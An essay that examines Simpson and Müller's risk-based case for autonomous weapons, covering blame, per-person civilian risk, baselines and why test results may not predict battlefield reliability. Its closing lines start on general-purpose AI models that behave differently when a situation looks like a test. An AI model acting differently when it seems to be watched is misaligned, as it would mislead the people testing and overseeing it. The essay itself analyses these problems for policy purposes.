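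If the bridge collapses, the tolerance level helps to show who is at fault. A driver who ignores the sign and takes a seven-ton truck across is to blame. So is an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, and probably the inspector who approved the work. If the engineer met a legal standard and had no reason to know it was too lax, Simpson and Müller assign the moral responsibility to the public. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, and protecting against it would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, nobody is at fault for the deaths.

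The second example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose it should do so in no more than one patient in 1,000. A doctor who sees one patient hallucinate cannot tell whether the drug meets that standard, because the answer depends on how many other people took it and how many of them hallucinated. Likewise, neither one dead farmer nor one accurate strike shows whether an autonomous weapon is reliable enough.

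The drug's manufacturer knows that its product will harm some patients, so it is responsible for the harm and may owe them compensation. But it is not to blame if the drug meets the required standard, because nobody can be blamed for failing to do more than morality requires. Simpson and Müller conclude that engineered systems create a blameworthiness gap, in which a malfunction harms someone but nobody is to blame because everyone met the standard.

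### Who has to do what

Public authorities have to decide how reliably an autonomous weapon must confine its attacks to legitimate targets, then test and license it. Engineers have to build it to that standard, and commanders may use it only in the conditions that the standard covers. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (Müller 2016) gives the example of a commander who assigns an armed drone an area of ocean that, on good evidence, only the enemy's navy occupies. Like Harpy's crew, the commander has to consider civilians before the launch.

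Suppose regulators license an anti-tank drone for open desert, and it destroys a truck and kills the farmer driving it. The commander is to blame if he sent the drone into a village instead, the engineers if they skipped a test, and the regulators if they forgot that farmers cross the desert. If all of them did what they should have, nobody is to blame for the farmer's death, and it falls into the blameworthiness gap.

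Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor on collective responsibility, points out that in almost every case one or more people are plainly responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for what follows. Simpson and Müller can agree, since the gap they describe concerns only blame. In the drone case, the army might still owe the farmer's family an explanation and compensation.

The farmer also keeps his right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller use a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson between infringing a right and violating it. Someone infringes a right by acting against another person's claim, and violates it only if they ought not to have done so. If a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, doing so infringes the one worker's right but does not violate it. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon's mistakes could also be infringements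 rather than violations.

The distinction allows for their conclusion but doesn't establish it, because they still have to show that deploying the weapon was permissible. The trolley case does little to show this. Diverting the trolley seems acceptable because one person dies instead of five, and they have promised not to rely on that sort of reasoning.

### Four ways to distribute a risk

The opposing view is that the tolerance level must be strict, meaning that someone is to blame whenever an autonomous weapon kills a non-combatant. Travellers on a bridge accept a small risk in return for a shorter journey, but civilians in country A never agreed to the risk from country B's autonomous weapons, and no payment could make up for the loss of their lives. Country B also seems to protect its own soldiers by moving the danger onto those civilians. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version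 of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and every Rat, Badger and Mole has to walk.

They make the objection more precise with James Lenman's Precaution Thesis. Contractualists hold that people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects, and Lenman's *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008) examines how contractualists can accept risky activities. His thesis requires people who impose a risk to take all reasonable precautions, "aiming any precautions we take at the safety of each affected person". A smaller expected number of deaths does not justify a policy if some people have no reason of their own to accept it.

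In the example, each person in a population of 20 million has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying if the government does nothing. Lenman contrasts policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
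| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to nine fewer expected deaths than E, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they would have faced without any intervention. They can reasonably ask why they should accept that added risk for other people's benefit. The supporter of a strict tolerance level thinks country A's civilians are in the same position.

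Simpson and Müller reply that the civilians' position is closer to policy G. They argue that the civilians are already in a war zone before the machines arrive, so the machines should be judged by whether they make the civilians safer there. They call a non-combatant's risk of unjust death r1 when the force is all human and r2 when it includes autonomous weapons. If r2 is lower than r1, the civilians gain as well as the soldiers. Simpson and Müller compare this to a council that builds a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers benefit if they are now less likely to drown.

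Policy H would be fairer than G because it spreads the same number of expected deaths equally, and the Precaution Thesis requires H when it is available. Simpson and Müller claim that H is not available here, since the machines remove country B's soldiers from danger but leave the civilians in some danger. Rejecting G merely because it is unequal would keep people in danger because others cannot be made equally safe. Simpson and Müller point out that, by the same reasoning, Oskar Schindler would have been wrong to rescue some people when he could not rescue everyone.

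Their argument therefore places two conditions on an autonomous weapon:

1. r2 < r1.
2. r2 is as low as is technologically feasible.

The stricter condition sets the tolerance level. Engineers must build a machine that never attacks the wrong person if they can; otherwise, "the best we can do is good enough". Simpson and Müller add that a law might still hold someone liable for every wrongful death, since that could encourage manufacturers to be more careful.

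Simpson and Müller expected some weapons to meet both conditions. The easiest cases are in the air, under water, in space and in almost uninhabited country. They thought that machines might, within a decade, be able to pick out Russian armour crossing into eastern Ukraine, or the pick-up trucks with heavy guns that Islamic State used in Syria. It is less clear that these last examples meet the conditions, because recognising an armed truck does not show who is next to it. They accepted that an enemy might use human shields and that the software would then need to assess proportionality.

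A bereaved family might not care that the farmer's risk had fallen before he died. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes that contractualists compare both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. This gives the death more weight than comparing risks alone would, but it probably does not defeat Simpson and Müller's argument. An all-human force would also kill someone, so the worst complaint would be equally serious in either case, and the lower risk would still favour the machines.

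### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

Simpson and Müller do not claim to know whether r2 is lower than r1. The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects it to be, and another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, expects the opposite.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin expects machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure, because it has no life to protect. It need not become angry or frightened. It may have better sensors, and it can combine information from more sources than a person can in the time available. It could also avoid the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report abuses that they might cover up.

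Arkin supports the comparison with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, by damaging property unnecessarily or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

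These answers are strong evidence that real soldiers often fall short of the rules, but they do not give a value for r1 because they concern attitudes, beatings and damaged property rather than the rate of wrongful killing. Arkin compared soldiers with a forecast of how autonomous weapons would perform, and he listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve.

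The survey's setting is another weakness. In a statement carried by The World (2013), Arkin said he intended such systems for total war, not for places with high concentrations of civilians. He added that he did not advocate robots as weapons, although he considered their use largely inevitable. The soldiers in the survey were fighting among civilians in Iraq, so we can learn little from their failings about how machines and soldiers would compare in the kind of war Arkin had in mind.

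Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects to any such comparison. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by showing that other officers kill three. Sparrow says the standard for deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is arguably perfection, even if people seldom meet it. He concludes that only a consequentialist, who judges conduct by its results, could accept a machine merely because it breaks the rules less often than people do.

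The charge is fair to Arkin's argument, which Simpson and Müller also describe as consequentialist. It is less effective against their own. A soldier can meet Sparrow's standard and still kill a civilian through a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented. If the people who built and deployed a machine took all feasible care, they may be just as blameless for its mistakes. They know that some mistakes will happen over thousands of attacks, but so does a general who sends out thousands of infantrymen. Simpson and Müller can also give each civilian a reason that does not depend on the total, namely that he or she is safer.

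### The choice of baseline

Many armies no longer fight with an all-human force. If a commander decides against an autonomous drone, the most likely replacement is the same drone with an operator who approves each attack. Suppose that, over a campaign, a civilian's risk of death would be:

- 40 in 100,000 from infantry and artillery;
- 30 in 100,000 from autonomous drones;
- 20 in 100,000 from the same drones with operators.

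The autonomous drones pose an acceptable risk when compared with the infantry, but they expose each civilian to one and a half times the risk that the supervised drones do.

The second condition excludes them on only one of two readings. If r2 only has to be as low as possible for a machine that attacks by itself, the supervised drones are irrelevant. If it has to be as low as possible for the whole force, the army must keep the operators. Simpson and Müller write mainly about building better robots, which suggests the first reading, but the Precaution Thesis supports the second, since an operator who catches mistakes is a precaution. A civilian could reasonably ask why the army removed it.

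This stricter baseline weakens several of Arkin's points. An operator in a distant base does not have to shoot first to stay alive and can also use the drone's sensors. An autonomous weapon would have to do better by avoiding human bias, anger or fatigue, or by reacting faster. It might, since Arkin notes that people have also misused remotely piloted drones, but a survey of infantry in Iraq cannot show that it would.

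But supervision is not always possible or useful. A submarine may have to stop communicating to stay hidden, an enemy can jam a drone's link, and an operator may have as little time to judge as the Patriot crews did in 2003. The alternative in such cases might be an aircraft with a pilot, a different weapon or no attack at all. The fairest baseline seems to be the safest feasible way of achieving the military objective, or giving up the objective if every available way would endanger civilians too much.

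Introducing machines can also change how people fight. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic answer the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who defends autonomous weapons against several common criticisms. They argue that machines deserve scrutiny because they transform the role of human decision-makers, even if the machines do not decide as people do. The risk argument's r2 must therefore include what the people in the force do. If commanders approve more attacks or check fewer of them because they trust the software, testing the software alone will not reveal the extra deaths.

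### Why the risk must be counted per person

Autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes per attack than soldiers and still put civilians at greater risk. Suppose that soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks in a district, 2% of the attacks hit the wrong target, and each wrongful hit kills one civilian. The expected number of deaths is 20. If autonomous weapons halve the error rate to 1%, but are so cheap that the army carries out 5,000 attacks, the expected number of deaths rises to 50.

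For each civilian, the risk is

attacks × rate of wrongful hits × deaths per wrongful hit ÷ number of civilians.

This gives 20 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 5,000, with soldiers and 50 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 2,000, with the machines. The machines are twice as accurate, but each civilian is two and a half times as likely to die. At 5,000 attacks, the machines' error rate would have to fall below 0.4% for r2 to be lower than r1.

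Simpson and Müller define r1 and r2 per person, so their first condition gives the right answer here. But their example of a tolerance level, one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants, could mislead a regulator, because an army can meet that ratio and still multiply its attacks. Erich Riesen makes the same mistake more directly in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He suggests setting a tolerance level for non-combatant deaths as a percentage of all lives lost in a type of attack. A regulator could use such a percentage to compare two weapons in the same attack, but would also need a limit on how often the army uses them.

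The comparison has to count the civilians killed in reaching the same military result. Soldiers who needed three years to win and mistakenly killed 20 civilians a year would kill 60, while the machines might win in one year and kill 50. An army that claims this benefit should have some evidence that the additional attacks will shorten the war.

Counting only "unjust" deaths also creates a problem. Simpson and Müller hold that a killing in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right, and that a blameless malfunction infringes that right without violating it. Read literally, r2 would then leave out the deaths that the argument is supposed to justify, and a dangerous machine could have an r2 of zero. The argument works only if r1 and r2 count every non-combatant whom the force attacks by mistake.

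Recording incidental harm to civilians, as well as mistaken attacks, would be safer. If an army carries out five times as many attacks, far more civilians may die beside legitimate targets, even if each attack is proportionate. A parent living nearby has as much reason to fear these attacks as the mistaken ones.

### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

Country B's soldiers gain the most from autonomous weapons, because they can stay out of danger. Simpson and Müller deny that this gain justifies any additional danger to country A's civilians. They reject what the philosopher Jeff McMahan calls the priority of combatants, the claim that soldiers may make themselves safer by using tactics that put civilians in more danger. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin proposed such a priority in 2005. If Kasher and Yadlin were right, an army could sometimes use autonomous weapons even where r2 was higher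 than r1. On Simpson and Müller's view, it may not do so even to save 200 of its soldiers, if one additional civilian would die as a result.

It is harder to say how much danger soldiers must accept to make civilians safer still. Simpson and Müller treat a policy like H as unavailable because the technology removes all the danger to one group. But the army chooses how to use the technology. It could send a patrol to check a building before the machine attacks, which would expose the patrol to some danger and lower r2. Simpson and Müller ask for the lowest risk that is technologically feasible, which leaves open whether a commander must send the patrol.

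Riesen gives soldiers' safety more weight. He starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, and extends it to psychological harm and guilt. He thinks a machine would only need to match the average performance of human-operated systems. Fewer young people would then have to decide whether to kill, and the blame for mistakes would be spread among designers, companies and governments. He compares blame to pain, where one unit for each of 100 people seems better than 100 units for one person.

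These may be good reasons to relieve soldiers of the task if civilians are no worse off. But they cannot justify any increase in r2, because civilians gain nothing from a foreign drone operator's peace of mind. The average is also a low standard if some operators and armies do much better than others.

Risk can also move from one group of civilians to another. Suppose a district has 90,000 townspeople and 10,000 hill farmers, and an all-human force exposes each of them to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, for ten expected deaths. Autonomous weapons cut the townspeople's risk to 1 in 45,000, but they often mistake the farmers' tools for rifles, so the farmers' risk rises to 4 in 10,000. Expected deaths fall to 2 + 4 = 6, and so the average risk falls too. For the farmers, however, this is the same as policy F. Simpson and Müller's argument therefore requires r2 to be below r1 for each group that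 the weapon affects differently, because the average for country A's whole population could fall even if one group's risk rose.

### The side that fights unjustly

An army that offers civilians a safer kind of attack creates the danger they face, whereas the council in the dam example does not cause the floods. Sparrow raises this problem when he discusses the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. He thinks that consent to autonomous weapons in such circumstances would be coerced, since the civilians would be choosing between two threats to their lives. Those civilians might also belong to a country that did nothing to deserve the attack.

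This objection is strongest when the attacker is an aggressor. An army that has no right to invade cannot treat the risk from its own soldiers as outside its control. It could reduce that risk to zero by staying at home, which is the level its victims are entitled to, so no weapon it uses can make r2 lower. If it invades anyway, the argument can show that it should choose the weapon that kills fewer civilians, but not that it may attack.

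Simpson and Müller say they take no position on who is liable to attack in war, and use the traditional distinction between combatants and non-combatants for simplicity. Some just war theorists, including McMahan, hold that soldiers who defend their country against aggression have done nothing to lose their right to life. Simpson and Müller think readers can easily adjust the argument to fit that view, but the adjustment can remove the benefit of accuracy. Suppose an invader's troops would kill 90 defending soldiers and 10 civilians, while its machines would kill 98 soldiers and 2 civilians. On the traditional view, using the machines reduces the number of wrongful deaths from 10 to 2. If the defending soldiers are not liable to attack either, all 100 deaths are wrongful in both cases.

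The law of armed conflict avoids this difficulty by imposing the same rules on both sides. This is sensible because almost every government claims to be fighting justly, but it does not show that an unjust attack becomes permissible once it is accurate enough. Riesen limits his argument to just wars. Simpson and Müller's argument needs the same limit if it is to justify attacks as well as compare weapons.

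### Who decides what is feasible

Simpson and Müller allow engineers to stop strengthening the bridge when more strength would cost too much. Their second condition for autonomous weapons requires the lowest risk that is technologically feasible and does not mention cost. Suppose that a new sensor would triple the price of a drone and lower a civilian's risk from 10 in a million to 9 in a million. Simpson and Müller's account of the bridge suggests that an army might decline to buy the sensor, but their second condition seems to require it. Elsewhere they write that the gap between r1 and r2 should be as large as is "reasonably possible", which leaves some room for judgement.

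In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating notes that American environmental, health and safety regulation often uses standards stricter than a simple comparison of costs and benefits. Keating defends these standards by arguing that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. The legal duty to take feasible precautions may be the best model for the second condition. Under that duty, an army could refuse a useless expense but could not save money by leaving out a sensor that would clearly protect people.

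Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that Simpson and Müller have found a fair way to choose the standard. They call Simpson and Müller "deflationists" for regarding the lack of someone to blame as neither new nor a serious problem. They agree that some of these responsibility gaps are acceptable, but think it is "close to question-begging" to assume that regulators can set a reasonable standard of care for AI as they do for bridges. Many companies and users may influence an AI system's behaviour, and perhaps none of them can predict it. If nobody can, it is unclear what care they should have taken.

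They also worry that a phrase like "as low as technologically feasible" would let engineers set the limit themselves. In medical negligence cases, courts used to rely exclusively on professional opinion, but have moved away from this because that opinion could be biased or too conservative. Similarly, an engineer could sincerely believe that nobody was to blame for an accident when an informed outsider would disagree.

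The second complaint is partly unfair, because Simpson and Müller give the task of setting the tolerance level to public authorities and describe it as a moral judgement as well as a technical one. But formal authority does not make a ministry independent when it is buying the weapon, since it has to rely on the maker for much of the evidence and also wants the weapon to work.

The first complaint is more serious. The bridge engineers know roughly how often the river floods, and the drug company can count hallucinations. If testers cannot estimate r2 for an autonomous weapon where an army will use it, nobody can show that either condition is met. Because reliability depends on the task and the user, as Wood points out, one licence also could not cover every use of the weapon. The two conditions are not refuted by these difficulties, but an army has no right to assume it has satisfied them,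 and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also question whether people will take the care the argument assumes. They describe military personnel who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully, but lack the training or the capacity to resist pressure from their superiors. Simpson and Müller would blame someone for that failure. Blaming someone afterwards lowers the risk only if it changes how armies train people, so a realistic estimate of r2 should include the mistakes of badly trained and overworked staff.

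### What Simpson and Müller leave open

Simpson and Müller recommend regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them. They consider their two conditions necessary for using the weapons justly, but not enough to settle whether an army may use them, all things considered. They reply to the objection that machine killing is disrespectful by predicting that people will get used to it, but they leave several other objections unanswered: that a government with such weapons might wage war without the public's consent, that it would depend less on soldiers, who might refuse to fight in an unjust war, and that the weapons might cause widespread psychological damage.

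They also take seriously the objection that safer wars would be easier to start. Riesen replies that people could say the same about any technology that protects soldiers, and that whether autonomous weapons are worse in this respect is an empirical question. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, goes further and argues that the weapons can give states an alternative to war and make it less likely that another party will start one.

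Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows which effect will be larger. A limited strike might replace either an invasion or a negotiation. This matters to the risk argument because r1 and r2 compare two ways of fighting a war already taking place, and so leave out any change in how often wars happen. If autonomous weapons reduced a civilian's risk in each war by a third but made wars twice as frequent, the civilian's risk over a lifetime would rise by about a third.

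## Why test results can fail to predict what an advanced weapon will do

Simpson and Müller's two conditions both depend on r2, a civilian's risk of unjust death from a force that includes autonomous weapons. Nobody can measure r2 directly before a war, so engineers run trials, count the errors and infer how the weapon will behave in battle. This inference is fairly reliable for a pressure mine, whose fuse responds to weight in much the same way on a test range and in a farmer's field. It becomes less reliable as weapons grow more sophisticated, for several reasons. An army can account for some of them with a wider margin of error, but others can leave it with no estimate of r2 at all.

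### The crew and the place

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood argues that a weapon is reliable only for a particular task, place and user. Part of his argument is that a crew can rely on a weapon only if they can predict what it will do. A dog's owner can often predict its behaviour when a stranger cannot. Similarly, a drone may be reliable for the engineers who built it but unreliable for conscripts who received it last week.

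Wood also expects autonomous weapons to need more support than a rifle does. A robotic rifleman would require at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and its performance would depend on how well they maintained it and how quickly they countered jamming, neither of which a laboratory test measures. The weather can also change a weapon's reliability within an hour, for example when glare from snow blinds an optical sensor.

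An average error rate can be badly misleading. Suppose a drone hits the wrong target in 0.2% of attacks with an experienced crew in open desert, but in 3% of attacks with a new crew in towns. If nine in ten attacks are in the desert and the rest are in towns, the overall error rate is 0.48%. A regulator who relied on that figure would understate the error rate in towns by a factor of about six.

Wood does not consider this an objection to autonomous weapons, since it is true of every weapon. He thinks commanders should consider it when deciding where and with whom to use them. He also thinks the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using conventional ones, which is also the comparison between r2 and r1. His advice to commanders works well when a crew knows which conditions matter, as a soldier knows that sand jams a rifle, but it is harder to follow when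 nobody knows which features of a place will confuse the software.

### What a run of perfect trials is worth

A drone that attacks the right target in 300 trials out of 300 may still make mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. For n trials without an error, the upper bound p comes from

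(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To support a bound of 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, all under the same conditions. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes how drug companies use the rule behind the first figure, the "rule of three", for side effects that no patient in a study has suffered.

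In the earlier example of an army that multiplied its attacks by five, the machines' error rate had to fall below 0.4%. Showing this would take about 750 trials without an error, which may be affordable for a cheap drone but not for an expensive missile. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup, as the drug-safety article points out. If only 60 of 3,000 error-free trials took place near a crowded market, the upper bound on the error rate near markets is 3/60, or 5%.

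A weapon's error rate applies to every chance it has to make a mistake, not just the times it fires. Patriot, for example, seldom fired but had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that for such a system even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, which officials might reasonably think safe, could mean hundreds of attacks on its own side in a major campaign.

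In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Armies make far fewer attacks than drivers cover miles, so a weapon's error rate per attack should be easier to bound. But unlike a car company, which can test on the roads where its customers will drive, an army cannot test a weapon among the civilians of a country it has not yet fought in.

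The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Flying a drone 300 times past the same six trucks on the same range provides much less evidence than flying it past 300 different vehicles in different places. In an extreme case, if the 300 trials fell into 30 batches and every trial in a batch had to give the same result, the tester would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 10%.

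*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses this problem for nuclear power plants and autonomous vehicles. It finds that in some scenarios a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. This is because we would expect a perfect record from repeating one easy test, while a few scattered failures may show that the tests varied.

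Engineers normally test conventional safety-critical software in trials and also analyse its design and code, which the American safety standard requires. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that most established methods for such analysis cannot be used with machine learning. More of the evidence for safety then has to come from trials, although they are least informative about rare failures.

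Even conventional software can fail in a situation that everyone knew would arise. Scharre recounts how the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

When tests can't show how likely a failure is, people have to rely on judgement, and their estimates can differ enormously. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests to Scharre that the engineers' estimate was more accurate. A defence ministry that wants to buy a weapon may be under similar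 pressure to accept the lower estimate of risk.

### When the background changes

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that weapons built on modern AI need separate oversight. They include any system that depends on machine learning to function and uses it to help select targets or apply force, even under human supervision. They exclude Harpy, which they consider predictable because it follows a simple tracking rule. A neural network, by contrast, adjusts millions of internal values until its answers fit a set of example images, and its makers may not know which image features those answers depend on.

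Simmons-Edler and colleagues are particularly concerned about brittleness, a rapid fall in performance when the input differs from the training examples, sometimes in ways a person would consider irrelevant. In their hypothetical example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. The developers might keep adjusting it until it does well there, without noticing that the changes make it worse in the tropics.

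Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured an effect of this kind in synthetic aperture radar, which produces images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. Shaya trained a standard neural network to identify 40 models of civilian vehicle, using images taken on sandstone and bare soil. The network identified the right model in 96.8% of other images from the same two settings, but in 22.8% of images from a factory site, an urban area and woodland.

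To find out why, Shaya repeated the training with parts of the images blanked out. In a version of the test that mixed all five settings, the network named the right model 63.3% of the time even when a square covered the whole vehicle, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The background evidently contained clues to which vehicle had been parked there. These clues were misleading in new settings, where the network did better (30.8%) when the images showed only the vehicle and the area immediately around it. A second network, pre-trained by other researchers on about 180,000 radar images, depended on the background even more and scored 16.8% on the new settings.

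The task was to tell 40 models apart, and a weapon that mistook one lorry for another might still have a lawful target, so these figures do not mean that a weapon would attack the wrong target three times out of four. Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, and the training set for the change of scene was only a quarter the size of the test set. But other networks scored between 12.9% and 33.6% in official results on the same test, so the low score is not unique to Shaya's network. The older benchmark of ten military vehicles has a similar weakness. The network scored 99.1% on it with whole images and 73.3% with the vehicle blanked out.

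Infrared detectors can also perform very differently from one set of images to another. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports how well one detector marked the pixels belonging to small targets, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The detector scored 0.608, 0.291, 0.543 and 0.001 on four sets of images. Someone who had seen only the 0.608 would have had no reason to expect the 0.001. The researchers had added a set of satellite images of tiny ships, very different from the usual images, to show how sensitive current methods are to such changes.

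A weapon's designers can respond by programming it to attack only when the match is good, but this assumes that the software's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had learned 30 vehicle models from images taken at a steep angle and ten others only from images taken at a shallow angle. Shown the ten at the steep angle, it identified 9% of the images correctly and assigned 89.5% of them to one of the 30 models it had seen from that angle. An army could face the same problem if its image library covered enemy vehicles thoroughly but local farm machinery only in part. The software might then label a tractor as a known military vehicle instead of as unrecognised.

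Some of this loss is predictable. Accuracy in Shaya's tests averaged 57% when the nearest training images differed by 15 degrees in viewing angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Since a radar operator knows the viewing angle, Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst when the library has no images from a similar angle. An autonomous weapon could be designed not to attack in the same situation. But there is no comparable scale for how much one town differs from another, so a commander moving from a sandstone town to a factory district might know that accuracy will fall but not by how much.

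### An enemy who studies the weapon

Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for a weapon's weaknesses. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar recognition, lists jamming and adversarial perturbations among the things a system must withstand. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to make the software misclassify it. Scharre adds spoofing (sending false data) and what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an enemy exploits a weapon's predictable reactions without breaking into its computer.

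An average error rate from testing can be misleading because an enemy can deliberately create the conditions that cause errors. For example, a drone's software might misidentify a vehicle under just one of 1,000 camouflage patterns. Testers who choose patterns at random will measure an error rate of 0.1%, but an enemy who discovers the right pattern can paint it on every vehicle and raise the rate to 100%. The danger to civilians is greater if a cheap marking can instead make the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

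People have also fallen for camouflage and decoys throughout the history of war. But soldiers who discover a dummy tank can warn the next unit within minutes, and the things that fool people are at least familiar to other people. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which a neural network classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the experiment is poor evidence of current error rates, but it shows why testers may not think of the inputs that an enemy eventually finds.

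An army can reduce the problem by using a weapon briefly, before the enemy has time to study it, and by updating the software when a new trick appears. But the earlier trials tested only the old software. The Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after substantial changes, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that it does not define what counts as a substantial change to a model. If an army updates its drones every week, it may never have time to run 3,000 trials on the version it is using.

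Testers also cannot reproduce an encounter with enemy software they have never seen. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes and automated trading made the fall worse. Traders kept their programs secret from one another, so nobody could test how the programs would interact. Two armies at war have no regulator to stop their machines, whereas stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast.

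### A hundred copies of one mistake

Identical weapons running identical software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas soldiers make different ones. For example, suppose there are two fleets of 100 drones, and each drone has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian during an operation. In the first fleet, the failures are independent. In the second, there is a 1% chance that a single flaw makes every drone attack a civilian at once.

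| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1% |

If each failure kills one civilian, the expected number of deaths is one for both fleets. Each civilian's risk is the same, so the fleets are equally acceptable under Simpson and Müller's first condition. But in the worst case the shared flaw kills 100 people, while the independent failures almost certainly kill no more than four or five. A government might reasonably prefer the fleet with independent failures, because a small community can recover from one death but perhaps not from the loss of everyone in it.

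The shared flaw is also harder to detect in advance. The second fleet would complete 99 out of 100 operations without any failure, so its record would look better than the first fleet's until it failed. Firing 100 copies under the same conditions would not solve this, because it tests for a shared flaw only once.

Scharre brought this problem into the debate about autonomous weapons in a 2016 report. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems that leave little time to intervene, accidents are unlikely on any given day but inevitable in the long run. One of Scharre's examples is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. Having several generators protected the plant if one failed, but not if a wave flooded nearly all of them, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

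Scharre then asked what would have happened in 2003 if the Patriot batteries had been fully autonomous. The conditions that led to the loss of the British Tornado could easily have recurred, and a battery that nobody could observe or stop might have shot down more friendly aircraft. The crews failed to prevent the first mistakes, but people later managed to halt the system. Scharre concluded that an operator can be a valuable fail-safe even when no better than the machine at identifying targets.

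He probably overstates the contrast with human soldiers. He writes that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way, but armies work hard to make soldiers act alike. The Patriot crews, who had learned to trust the software, also shared a flaw. People still seem more varied than copies of a program, and one sceptical officer can refuse an order that the rest obey.

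Copies have an advantage, though, because people can stop them all once they notice a problem, and fix them all with one repair. If the army sends its 100 drones in batches of ten and checks the results of each batch before launching the next, a flaw that affects every drone will show up in the first ten. The worst case falls from 100 deaths to 10, and the expected number from 1 to 0.1.

The harm from a failure that testing missed depends on how much the weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre compares HARM, an American radar-seeking missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, with Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target, and a crew that sees something go wrong can stop launching more. But Harpys already in the air may be impossible to recall, and they have about 33 times as long as a HARM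 to find the wrong radar. Scharre's hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles would be more dangerous, since it could repeat its mistake until it ran out of ammunition.

### Models that behave differently in a test

The difficulties described so far arise because tests differ from war in ways the testers did not notice or could not reproduce. A general-purpose AI model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

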